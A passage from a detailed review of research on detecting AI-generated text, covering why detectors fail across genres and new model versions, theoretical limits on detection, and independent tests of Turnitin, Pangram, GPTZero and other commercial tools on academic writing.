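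Xia and colleagues then measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, to see whether any explained the failures. For transfer between kinds of text, none remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing so many features at once. The failures are therefore more likely to come from many small differences than from a single one that developers could remove.

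Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *DetectRL*. A RoBERTa classifier trained on arXiv abstracts scored an F1 of 1.00 on other arXiv abstracts, but 0.78 on stories, 0.76 on news and 0.71 on reviews. Its average on those three other kinds of text was 0.75, while a classifier trained on reviews averaged 0.84 on abstracts, stories and news. Formal academic prose therefore seems to be poor training data for a general detector, although this matters less to a journal that checks only abstracts.

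### What one set of classifiers relied on

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (March 2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues used explainability methods to study these failures. They measured 38 linguistic features, kept the 30 most useful for each corpus, and trained four standard classifiers. One corpus, from the PAN 2025 competition, contains essays, news and fiction. The other, the full English COLING-2025 corpus, also includes scientific papers and peer reviews. The table shows F1 scores.

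| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |

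The support vector machine's score of 0.973 would have placed second in the PAN competition, but it wrongly flagged 6% of the human texts. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that the COLING classifiers transfer better because their training data is more diverse. The scores are weak evidence for this. Three of the four COLING classifiers scored 0.80 or lower, and a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.78, because about 64% of the PAN texts are machine-written.

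In their detailed analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest caught 6,141 of the 6,280 machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74%. Those counts give an F1 of 0.81 but a macro-F1 of only about 0.60. Macro-F1 was the competition's official measure, so the seventh place that Pudasaini and colleagues report for this classifier is doubtful.

To find out what the classifiers relied on, they used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature moves a classifier's output for one text away from its average output. If the average is 0.60 and a text gets 0.85, for example, one feature might account for 0.15 of the difference and the others for 0.10. On PAN, the most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a standard compression program could shrink the text.

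The program that counted paragraphs treated every line break as a new paragraph. The human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 "paragraphs" and 212 words, or roughly 12 words per paragraph, which is about the length of a wrapped line. The random forest may therefore have relied on the same kind of flaw that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found. The human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph, the same as the machine texts it caught.

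SHAP shows which features a classifier used, but doesn't prove that they caused its failure on another corpus. These results also come from classifiers built on countable features, and transformers may rely on other clues. Pudasaini and colleagues got better results by combining all four classifiers. On Ghostbuster's student essays, the combination trained on PAN scored 0.94, against 0.76 for the single classifier that had done best on PAN. They do not explain why the gain was so large, and they describe the combination as an average of probabilities in one place and a majority vote in another.

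## Do detectors keep working when new language models appear?

A detector can also fail on text from an LLM released after the detector was trained. OpenAI alone released at least 14 versions of its main text models between June 2023 and June 2026, so within a year of installing a detector, a journal may be checking text from several models that the detector was not trained on. In an early test by Mosca and colleagues, their classifier caught only a quarter of the papers written by a generator missing from its training data. Later tests show that detectors work on most new models but fail almost completely on a few.

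Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most detailed of these tests in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026). They drew 4,000 abstracts from their PNAS collection, 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences, and had 23 model versions rewrite every one. The versions came from OpenAI (14), Alibaba (5) and Meta (4) and date from June 2023 to August 2026. Each LLM reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The new abstracts therefore presented the original researchers' findings largely in the LLM's wording.

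For each detector, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 3,164 human abstracts and one LLM rewrite of each, and kept 791 other papers for testing. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 5,000 PNAS abstracts that no LLM had rewritten. They also converted quotation marks, dashes and line breaks to the same plain forms in human and machine texts, which removes the kind of formatting clue that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in other corpora.

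### Detectors trained only on earlier models

Detectors trained on rewrites by the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites, and at least 97.4% for every version. Detectors trained on that version and all the company's earlier ones caught a median of 99.3%.

A journal rarely has such training data when a new model comes out, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors on a company's earlier versions alone. Twenty of the 23 versions had a predecessor to train on, and for 18 of them the detection rate stayed above 85%, with a median of 95.4%. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family whose weights anyone can download. For Llama 4, the version just before Muse-Glimmer, the detector trained on Meta's earlier models had caught 99.2% of the rewrites.

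A detector's age was a poor predictor of these failures. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, but one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. Which company made a model also mattered less than the model's generation. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which dates from the same month.

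Detectors trained on new models can also miss text from old ones. The three detectors trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs. The detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's rewrites in 41 pairs. Published papers contain text from many generations of LLM, so a detector may miss the older text if its developer replaces old training examples with new ones.

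The sharp drops in detection for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer do not depend on one design choice. A simple word-frequency detector trained only on earlier versions caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Allowing a 5% false positive rate raised the RoBERTa detectors' detection rates to only 57.9% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno also tried two one-step prompts on 500 of the abstracts. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

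| Prompt and number of abstracts | GPT-5, trained on GPT-5 | GPT-5, trained on earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer, trained on Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer, trained on earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points, then new abstract (4,000) | 100.0% | 26.6% | 97.4% | 3.8% |
| Key points, then new abstract (500) | 99.0% | 10.2% | 84.6% | 2.6% |
| Rewrite in academic language (500) | 93.7% | 5.8% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
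| Improve clarity and coherence (500) | 95.1% | 7.9% | 75.3% | 7.1% |

The drop from the first row to the second shows the effect of the smaller training set. Detection falls further in the last two rows because the LLM was given the author's sentences. When the prompt asked it to improve clarity and coherence, the median detection rate across the 23 versions was 75.9%, even for detectors trained on the version they were tested on. The 99.9% figure therefore applies to heavy rewriting with a known prompt and plenty of training examples.

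Free detectors that had not been trained on any of these abstracts did far worse. With their thresholds reset to flag 1% of the human abstracts, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites, RADAR 0.5%, Binoculars 2.5% and Fast-DetectGPT 4.3%. The best result for any single version was 30.3%, by Binoculars on Llama 4. The strict threshold only partly explains these low rates, since the median AUCs were also low, between 0.55 and 0.67.

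### Measuring the distance between two vocabularies

LLMs differ in the words they favour. If two of them favour the same words, a detector trained on one should recognise the other. To test this idea, Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and compared every pair of versions with a standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of word frequencies P and Q, with M as their average, the formula is

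JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) is the sum, over all words, of P(word) × log₂(P(word) / M(word)). The result is 0 if the two models use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose two invented models know only three words.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| results | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| show | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| reveal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

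For model A, "results" contributes 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.50) = 0, and "show" contributes 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.25) = 0.50, so D(A‖M) is 0.50. Model B gives the same total, so the divergence is ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.50. If model B used "show" and "reveal" 25% of the time each, the two models would overlap more and the divergence would fall to about 0.16.

For each of the 253 pairs among the 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno averaged the detection rates in the two directions and compared the average with the divergence between the two vocabularies. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that pairs with more distant vocabularies always had lower detection. It was −0.92 for pairs from the same company and −0.74 for pairs from different companies. It was still −0.80 after they controlled for the time between releases, differences in length and whether both versions came from the same company.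 GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detection collapsed, also had the vocabularies farthest from those of their nearest predecessors.

Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the divergence as an early warning, since it requires only a sample of the new model's rewrites and no new detector. The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, and two collapses are too few to set the divergence at which a journal should retrain its detector. The measure would still be an easy way to decide which new models to test first.

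### Covering every model at once

A journal that had collected rewrites from all 23 versions could train a separate detector for each version and flag an abstract if any detector flags it, or it could train one detector on a mixture of all the rewrites.

Running the 23 detectors together catches nearly all machine-generated text, including 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it also wrongly flags 11.9% of human abstracts, or about one in eight. If each detector independently flagged a random 1% of human abstracts, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The actual rate was lower because the detectors often made mistakes on the same abstracts.

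The single pooled detector wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, and its median miss rate across the versions was 2.8%. However, it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although it had trained on some. Its training set held one rewrite per paper, or about 138 from each version, whereas the detector devoted to Muse-Glimmer had 3,164. The shortage of examples does not fully explain the misses, because when Nakajima and Mizuno trained on every available rewrite without changing other settings, the detector still missed 37.9% on average, and between 10.7% and 74.7% depending on the random split of the papers. A different training procedure might do better, but they did not find one that removed the problem.

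They also tried a compromise. Each of the 23 detectors ranks a new abstract against the human calibration abstracts, the program keeps the highest ranking, and a single threshold on that ranking flags 1% of human abstracts overall. To be flagged, an abstract therefore needs a higher ranking from at least one detector than it did before.

| Screen covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Median detection rate | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
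|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one shared threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The shared threshold is the best of the three for a journal that wants few false accusations, but someone has to train and run a detector for every new version.

In all three rows, the journal already has rewrites from the newest model. To test detectors before those rewrites are available, Nakajima and Mizuno added the versions in order of release. Pooled detectors built from the first 12 to 22 versions missed more than half of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The 22 older detectors running side by side missed only 17.8%, so they offer some protection against an unfamiliar model, but they also produce many false flags. Adding other companies' models to the pool did not help with GPT-5. A pooled detector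 trained on all 11 versions released before GPT-5 caught 26.7% of its rewrites, almost exactly the same share as with OpenAI's earlier versions alone.

### The same test on Pangram

Journals are more likely to buy a detector than to train one, so Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on the 5,000 human calibration abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model version. They used Pangram 3.3.2, the default in September 2026. Pangram labels a text as fully human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, and they counted a rewrite as missed only if it was labelled "fully human-written".

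Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. With 95% confidence, the true rate for abstracts like these is no higher than 0.11%. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 (26 of 400) to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer (319 of 400). Newer models were not consistently harder for it to detect. GPT-5's rewrites evaded the detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models, but Pangram caught them more often than any other model's, perhaps because the company had already trained it on GPT-5's text.

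These miss rates are not directly comparable with those of the RoBERTa detectors, because the RoBERTa detectors wrongly flag about 50 times as many human abstracts. Pangram would presumably catch more with a more lenient threshold, but customers get verdicts at the threshold the company chose. Pangram may also have had an advantage, because the rewrites it received kept their original curly quotation marks and long dashes, while the human abstracts had plain ones.

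The misses also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Only 40 of the 400 papers came from the health sciences, so that figure is less certain than the others.

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026. Its successor, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of the 20,100 web pages that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used as human-written controls, so false positives seem to have remained rare. This result does not measure whether Pangram 4 still misses four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

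All of this evidence comes from English abstracts in one journal. It leaves out Google's models and Anthropic's Claude, which Nakajima and Mizuno excluded because of Anthropic's requirements for using its models' output.

### Student essays and successive GPT models

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, an ETS study by Zhong, Hao and colleagues, looks for the same effect in test essays. The researchers had ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024 each write 100 answers to each of two public GRE questions, and compared these with 200 essays that candidates wrote in 2021. For each LLM, they trained one classifier on perplexity measurements from GPT-2 and another on seven measurements from e-rater, such as the rate of grammar errors and the average word length.

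When tested on essays by the LLM they had trained on, the perplexity classifiers were 91.0% to 99.7% accurate and the e-rater classifiers 94.8% to 99.5%. Perplexity worked slightly better when the training and test essays came from different LLMs of the same year, and when a classifier trained on 2024 models judged essays by 2023 models. The e-rater measurements did much better when the classifier trained on 2023 models and judged essays by 2024 models, which is the case that matters for a tool in use.

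Essays by GPT-4o and Gemini, the strongest 2024 models, had slightly higher perplexity than those by older models, which moved them towards the human range and may make them harder to detect. Human writers still made more mistakes. On ETS's measure of capitalisation and punctuation errors, candidates writing under time limits did at least twice as badly as any of the older or newer LLMs. Edited prose contains few such errors, so this difference would probably not help to detect machine-generated journal abstracts.

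Hao extended the study in 2026 to seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the same two questions and perplexity measurements. Each model wrote 400 essays, and 300 of them were used for training along with 100 human essays. Every detector was then tested on 100 essays by each model and the same 100 human essays.

The models fell into two groups. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini recognised essays from the other four with an AUC above 0.8, and often above 0.9. Detectors trained on o4-mini or GPT-5 did relatively well on each other's essays. Detectors trained on either group did poorly on essays from the other. Nakajima and Mizuno also found a break at GPT-5, using a different kind of detector and a different kind of writing, so the break probably reflects a real change in how OpenAI's models write.

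A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised each model's essays very well, and Hao recommends this approach to testing organisations. The pooled detector for PNAS abstracts was weak on one model, which gives some reason for caution. Hao reports AUCs rather than detection rates at a strict threshold, so a similar weakness might not show.

### Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

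Retraining can work only if human and machine text differ enough for some detector to tell them apart. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if that difference shrinks. They measured it with the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. TV runs from 0, when people and the LLM write the same texts equally often, to 1, when they never write the same text.

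A detector with a fixed threshold simply picks out a set of texts to flag, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts and flags 10% of human ones therefore proves that the distance is at least 0.7. Applying the same rule at every threshold limits the area under the whole curve:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, it can catch no more than 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

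The formula is proven, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better LLMs come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks imitated artificial three-token sequences more closely than smaller ones did. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they imitated, but the researchers could estimate the distance only after merging the vocabulary into five groups. Merging words can hide differences, so the shrinking estimates are weak evidence about the true distance. Companies also train chatbots to answer in a particular style, which does not necessarily make their prose more like people's.

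Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that it limits detection from a single sample, and that small differences add up over many samples. Suppose a person picks "show" over "reveal" 45% of the time and an LLM does so 55% of the time, a distance of 0.1. A single choice is almost no evidence of which one wrote the text. Over 100 independent choices, the person would use "show" about 45 times and the LLM about 55 times, each give or take 5, and counting them gives an AUC of about 0.92. With 400 choices, the AUC exceeds 0.99.

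The number of samples needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number needed, and detection becomes impossible only if the distance is zero. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. Longer passages also improved detection, even after a program had paraphrased the machine text, although paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 15%.

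Collecting more text helps detection less in a university than on social media, where an investigator can gather hundreds of posts from one account. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining short posts by the same author. A teacher could also join a student's essays, but if an LLM wrote only one of them, the others would weaken the evidence. An abstract is only about 250 words long, and its sentences are not independent samples because they share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases the amount of text a detector needs.

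The results for PNAS abstracts suggest that detecting heavy rewriting does not require more text or more samples. Catching 99.9% of rewrites at a 1% false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 between human and machine text, which puts the upper limit on AUC above 0.9999. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites were the hardest to catch for a detector trained on the same model, but that detector still caught 97.4% of them, so their distance from the human abstracts is at least 0.964. The distance also does not decline steadily from the GPT-4 of 2023 to the models of 2026, although the assumption of Sadasivan and colleagues predicts that it would. Detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer because they had learned how other models write, even though human and machine text were still distinguishable.

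The dispute is still open for lighter editing. When the request was to improve clarity and coherence, the detection rate for the hardest version was 36.6%, which establishes only that the distance is at least 0.356. A detector trained on more than the roughly 400 papers used in that test might find a larger distance. The PNAS rewrites also come from LLMs writing in their usual style. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone could train an LLM to imitate a particular group of writers, which would bring its text closer to theirs.

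## How accurate are the commercial tools on academic text?

Companies that sell detectors usually claim an accuracy of 99% or more, or a false positive rate below 1%. Independent tests since 2025 mostly support the low false positive rates, at least on text from before ChatGPT. In the same tests, detectors missed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the machine-generated text, depending on which LLM wrote it, how the testers prompted the LLM and what they counted as a flag.

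### What Turnitin claims

Turnitin's detector is part of the plagiarism checker that many universities use. According to Turnitin's help pages, a model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and labels it "AI" if the score is above a threshold. The document's score is the percentage of its sentences with that label. The program skips lists, headings, references, tables and code, and it needs at least 300 words of prose, so it cannot check a typical abstract submitted alone.

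Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". A fully human document contains no AI writing, so the 20% presumably refers to Turnitin's own score. If an honest essay has 60 sentences and the program mislabels 11 of them, the score is 18%, and the teacher sees an asterisk with no number or highlighted sentences. If the program mislabels 12, the teacher sees a score of 20% and the 12 sentences. The 1% therefore leaves out human essays with lower scores, even though the program mislabelled some of their sentences.

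In 2023, Turnitin added the asterisk and raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, both in response to customers' concerns about false positives. It has used the current display, which has no highlighting, since 8 July 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide.

Turnitin tests each new model on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. It ran the detector on 800,000 such texts in the product's first weeks on the market, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Samples of this size are easily large enough to measure a false positive rate of 1%. But the company publishes an upper limit instead of the rate it measured, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the papers.

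Turnitin's "sentence-level false positive rate" is about 4%, according to its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*. She explains it as the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human, which is different from the chance that a human-written sentence is highlighted. Of 1,000 highlighted sentences, about 40 would be human-written, and about 22 of those would be next to AI writing. The figure is an average over many documents, whereas in an essay that a student wrote without AI, every highlighted sentence is a mistake.

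Turnitin accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives low. In the company's own example, a paper that scores 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing, in which case the detector missed 23% of the AI sentences (15 of every 65). The program scores papers of only a few hundred words as a single block, so most of them come out near 0% or 100%, and it can label a short essay with some AI passages as entirely AI-written.

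In October 2026 Turnitin changed the design of its English model to mark the transitions between human and AI text more accurately. The newest LLMs it lists as detectable date from March 2026. A detector can also catch text from models it was not trained on, but the tests on successive models showed that it sometimes fails completely.

### What other companies claim, and the order against Workado

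Pangram and GPTZero advertise their accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. Pangram says the newest detectors are more than 99.9% accurate and calls the 99% claimed by older tools "unsuitable for academic use". GPTZero claims 99.5% accuracy on a benchmark by economists at the University of Chicago, compared with 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai.

Accuracy counts wrongly flagged human texts and missed machine texts equally, though the two errors have very different consequences for students. On 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, a detector is 99% accurate whether it wrongly flags 20 human texts and misses no machine texts, or flags no human texts and misses 20 machine texts.

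In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed an order against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Workado told customers that it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleges that the company trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only for academic content. The complaint therefore shows how badly a detector for one kind of writing can do on another, which researchers have also found with their own classifiers. It is not evidence that the detector failed on academic text.

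The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order does not bind other companies.

### Fourteen tools in 2023

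Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, ran one of the largest early comparisons. Nine researchers each contributed six documents:

- a text of about 10,000 characters in their own field, at undergraduate level, that had never been online;
- a similar text that they wrote in another language, such as Czech or Swedish, and translated into English by machine;
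- two texts by ChatGPT;
- a ChatGPT text that they edited by hand;
- a ChatGPT text that they reworded with Quillbot, a paraphrasing program.

In tests between March and May 2023, 14 tools each checked the same 54 documents. A document counted as flagged if the tool gave at least a 60% chance that it was AI-written, or an equivalent verdict in words.

Turnitin did best, with clearly correct verdicts on 41 of the 54 documents (76%). It flagged none of the 18 human-written texts, including the translated ones, and caught all 18 unedited ChatGPT texts. It missed four of the nine hand-edited texts and six of the nine that Quillbot had reworded. On average, the 14 tools missed about a fifth of the unedited texts, half of the edited ones and 71% of the reworded ones.

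With only 18 human-written documents, zero false positives is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck had also given the researchers access and knew the documents were part of a test.

GPTZero, by contrast, missed only three of the 36 machine texts but flagged nine of the 18 human ones. By Weber-Wulff and colleagues' counts, nine of its 42 positive verdicts were wrong, or 21%. They conclude that half of its positive verdicts would be false accusations, but half is the share of human texts that it flagged. The nine flagged human texts all received the weaker verdict, that the text "may include parts written by AI", rather than the verdict that AI wrote all of it. If only the stronger verdict counted, GPTZero would have had no false positives but would have missed 16 machine texts instead of three.

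Content at Scale labelled no document as machine-generated, so it was right about all 18 human texts and caught none of the 36 machine texts. It rated 25 of the machine texts as human or probably human and the other 11 as unclear. The FTC lists Content at Scale AI as Workado's former name. OpenAI's classifier, which the company withdrew later that year, flagged no human text and missed 16 of the 36 machine texts, including five that were unaltered ChatGPT output. The tools tested have since changed or disappeared.

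### The Chicago benchmark of 2025

The benchmark that GPTZero cites comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four LLMs write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length but different wording. They then ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. The table gives the error rates when a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a flag.

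| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The RoBERTa detector missed few machine-generated passages because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai rarely flagged human writing, but it missed more than a third of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

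The benchmark contains no academic text. Half of the passages are excerpts from novels, and the rest are news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. The results are good evidence that Pangram and GPTZero can recognise machine text generated from plain prompts, but little evidence of how either tool treats the stock phrases of a methods section.

Jabarian and Imas also tested each detector at the threshold that gave the largest gap between its detection rate and false positive rate in each genre. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Nobody could know these values in advance, and Jabarian and Imas chose them on the same passages they used for the test, so the resulting near-zero error rates are probably too low. Results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are closer to what a customer gets.

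Another of their tests is more useful to a university. They capped the false positive rate and compared how much machine text each detector missed. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only tool that met the limit without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. Even with a cap of 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the passages from most of the LLMs. But with 1,992 human passages, a cap of 0.01% allows no false positives, and even a detector that meets it could have a true false positive rate as high as about 0.15%.

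GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had read the wrong field in its software's output. That is plausible, because GPTZero's false positive rate in their test was identical at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, as it would be if the recorded number were close to a yes-or-no verdict. GPTZero reran the benchmark in 2026, and the accuracy figures in its advertising come from that rerun.

The correction changes little. At a threshold of 0.5, the economists' error rates give accuracies of 98.8% for GPTZero, 98.5% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai, all within a percentage point of GPTZero's figures. GPTZero scores higher than Pangram in both sets of figures because four-fifths of the passages are machine-written and it missed slightly fewer of them. By the economists' count, GPTZero also wrongly flagged 14 human passages, while Pangram flagged none.

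### Whole papers by Deep Research

A 2026 study in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* compared Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram on 160 much longer academic papers, 40 of each of four kinds. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. The fully generated papers came from GPT-4o with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a long report. The hybrid papers combined human sections with sections by ordinary GPT-4o. The "humanised" papers were the hybrids with the AI sections reworked, using a prompt, to sound more like a student's work. The table shows the average percentage of each paper that the tools attributed to AI.

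| Tool | Fully generated (100% AI) | Hybrid (46% AI) | Humanised (45% AI) | Human (0% AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 85.7% | 45.5% | 43.6% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 14.3% | 21.9% | 21.2% | 1.9% |
| Copyleaks | 14.0% | 23.2% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 0% |

Turnitin's average of 0% for the 40 fully generated papers covers only 21 of them. The other 19 received an asterisk instead of a number, so the researchers left them out. An asterisk means a score from 1% to 19%, so the true average for all 40 lies between 0.5% and 9%. A teacher would have seen either 0% or an asterisk on each paper and no highlighted sentences, so in practice Turnitin missed them all.

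The same omission makes Turnitin look better on hybrid papers. Seven of the 40 received an asterisk, and counting them would lower the average from 33.9% to between 28% and 31%. Three of the 40 human theses also received an asterisk, which means Turnitin had labelled a few of their sentences "AI", although a teacher would have seen no accusation.

GPTZero gave no fully AI-written paper a score above 27%, and Copyleaks gave none a score above 39%. Pangram's scores ranged from 33% to 99.9%. Every tool except Pangram did worse on fully AI-written papers than on hybrids, probably because different generators were used. Deep Research, which the researchers note was the most advanced option at the time, wrote the full papers, while ordinary GPT-4o wrote the AI sections of the hybrids. This fits the earlier evidence that a detector can be reliable on one LLM and almost useless on another.

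A smaller test of Turnitin supports this reading. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also founded an AI company, submitted 81 essays with varying shares of text by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. Its scores were often too high when 15% to 40% of the words came from an LLM and always too low when 70% to 100% did. But the scores rose with the share of AI text, which did not happen with the Deep Research papers. A vice-president of Turnitin replied that artificially mixed documents may differ from real student work.

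### Plain prompts and imitations

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. The human sample is 495 passages published before 2022, five by each of 99 well-known writers. A third of the writers are bloggers, a third write short fiction and a third are scientists with papers on arXiv.

Epoch AI then used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce 594 passages. For each writer, each LLM read the five real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. The researchers reduced that piece to a short request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and had the same LLM answer it without any samples. The two groups therefore cover the same topics and differ mainly in whether the LLM was imitating someone.

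Only a clean "AI" verdict counted as a catch. The table gives the number of passages each tool got wrong.

| Tool | Human, all (of 495) | Human, scientific (of 165) | Plain prompt, all (of 297) | Imitation, all (of 297) | Imitation, scientific (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

All three tools detected nearly all the text generated from a plain prompt, in every genre. They missed about a quarter of the passages in which an LLM imitated a particular scientist. Imitations of fiction writers were far easier to detect, and Pangram missed only one of 99.

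Miss rates on scientific text also depended on the LLM. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini but 4 of the 33 by Claude. With groups this small, the true miss rate for Gemini could be from about a third to two-thirds. Part of the gap comes from "Mixed" verdicts, which Epoch AI treated as misses because an LLM had written every word. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on all imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

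A student can easily get a chatbot to imitate their writing by pasting in a few old essays, and a researcher can do the same with a few published papers. Epoch AI tested only this method, without paraphrasing the output or editing it by hand.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* mentions an earlier Authors Guild test in which both Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts. The results for human scientific writing are better, but the 165 passages come from only 33 scientists, all established authors whose prose may differ from a first-year student's.

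### Graduate applications from before and after ChatGPT

Isley, Gaebler and Goel used a large set of real essays written for a single purpose before and after ChatGPT's release, which most testers lack. The essays come from 7,462 applications to a master's programme between 2020 and 2025, each containing at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was 1 December, the day after the release, so Isley and colleagues treat every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive. They used GPTZero 3.9 for their main results and Pangram 3.1 as a check. The ranges below cover those three years.

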